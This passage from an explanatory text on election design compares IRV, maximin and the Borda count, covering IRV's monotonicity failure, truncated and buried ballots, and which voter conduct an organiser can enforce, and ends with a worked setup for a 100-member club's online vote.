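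The example with R, M and L shows how IRV can fail by making a candidate lose because more people ranked that candidate first. R wins with the ballots as they stand. If R then wins over six of L's supporters, they change their ballots from L > M > R to R > L > M. R's first-place votes rise from 37 to 43, but L's fall from 34 to 28, one fewer than M's 29. L is eliminated, L's remaining ballots pass to M, and M beats R by 57 to 43.

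L's supporters could do this deliberately to elect M, but moving three votes straight to M is easier and less risky. The bigger problem is that the failure is hard to defend to R's supporters, whose candidate would have won if they had persuaded fewer people.

Maximin avoids this problem. Moving a candidate up a ballot can never lower that candidate's support against any rival or raise a rival's score. Durand suggests that an organiser who insists on this property should compare the rules that have it, and finds that their ranking depends largely on the number of candidates. In the model, maximin never does worse than plurality. However, burying can work under maximin, and a voter's lower choices can hurt their favourite.

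How an organiser treats short ballots should depend on the voting rule. IRV can accept them, because adding names to the end of a ballot never hurts the candidates already on it. An organiser using the Borda count has to choose how to score missing names, and one using maximin has to choose whether to compare votes or margins. Both must announce their choice before voting starts. Requiring complete rankings prevents truncating but not burying, and it forces people to rank candidates they know nothing about.

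### What conduct to forbid

An organiser can enforce a ban on double voting by giving each member a single-use code and recording which codes have been used, separately from the ballots. A ban on insincere voting can't be enforced in a similar way, because a ballot that ranks B first looks the same whether the voter prefers B or C. The organiser would detect a violation only if the voter admitted it, so the ban would restrain only people who chose to obey it.

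Rules against organised blocs are harder to write. The donation elections allowed persuasion but let the organisers cancel votes if they saw suspicious mobilisation. In a close vote, an organiser who has seen the count could use that discretion to choose the winner. For example, if nine voters desert C for B and B beats A by 41 to 40, cancelling one of their ballots produces a tie, which A wins alphabetically. It's better to list the offences in advance, such as buying votes, using another member's code or passing on a secret count, and to let someone who hasn't seen the totals decide whether a ballot is valid.

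### A worked decision for 100 voters

Suppose a club with 100 members is electing its chair from three candidates, in an online vote that lasts one week. The organiser doesn't know what the members prefer.

The organiser chooses IRV and accepts ballots that rank only some of the candidates. The website shows how many people have voted but nothing about their choices. Members can change their ballots until 6 pm on Sunday, and the deadline can be public because nobody can see the count. Three trustees hold shares of the key, and any two can open the ballots, so one trustee can't block the count. Two trustees could still open the ballots early, so all three candidates have to approve the trustees. After the count, the club publishes how many members cast each ranking so anyone can check the result.

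If the members' preferences match the 100-voter example, A wins, and B's supporters can't change that even if they learn the 40–32–28 split from a private poll or a leak.

If the preferences match the example with R, M and L instead, the same arrangements elect R, although 63 of the 100 members prefer M to R. With a live count, three of L's supporters might have noticed the problem and moved to M. A club that considers this result worse than the risk of burying should choose maximin before nominations open, while nobody knows which candidate the rule will favour.
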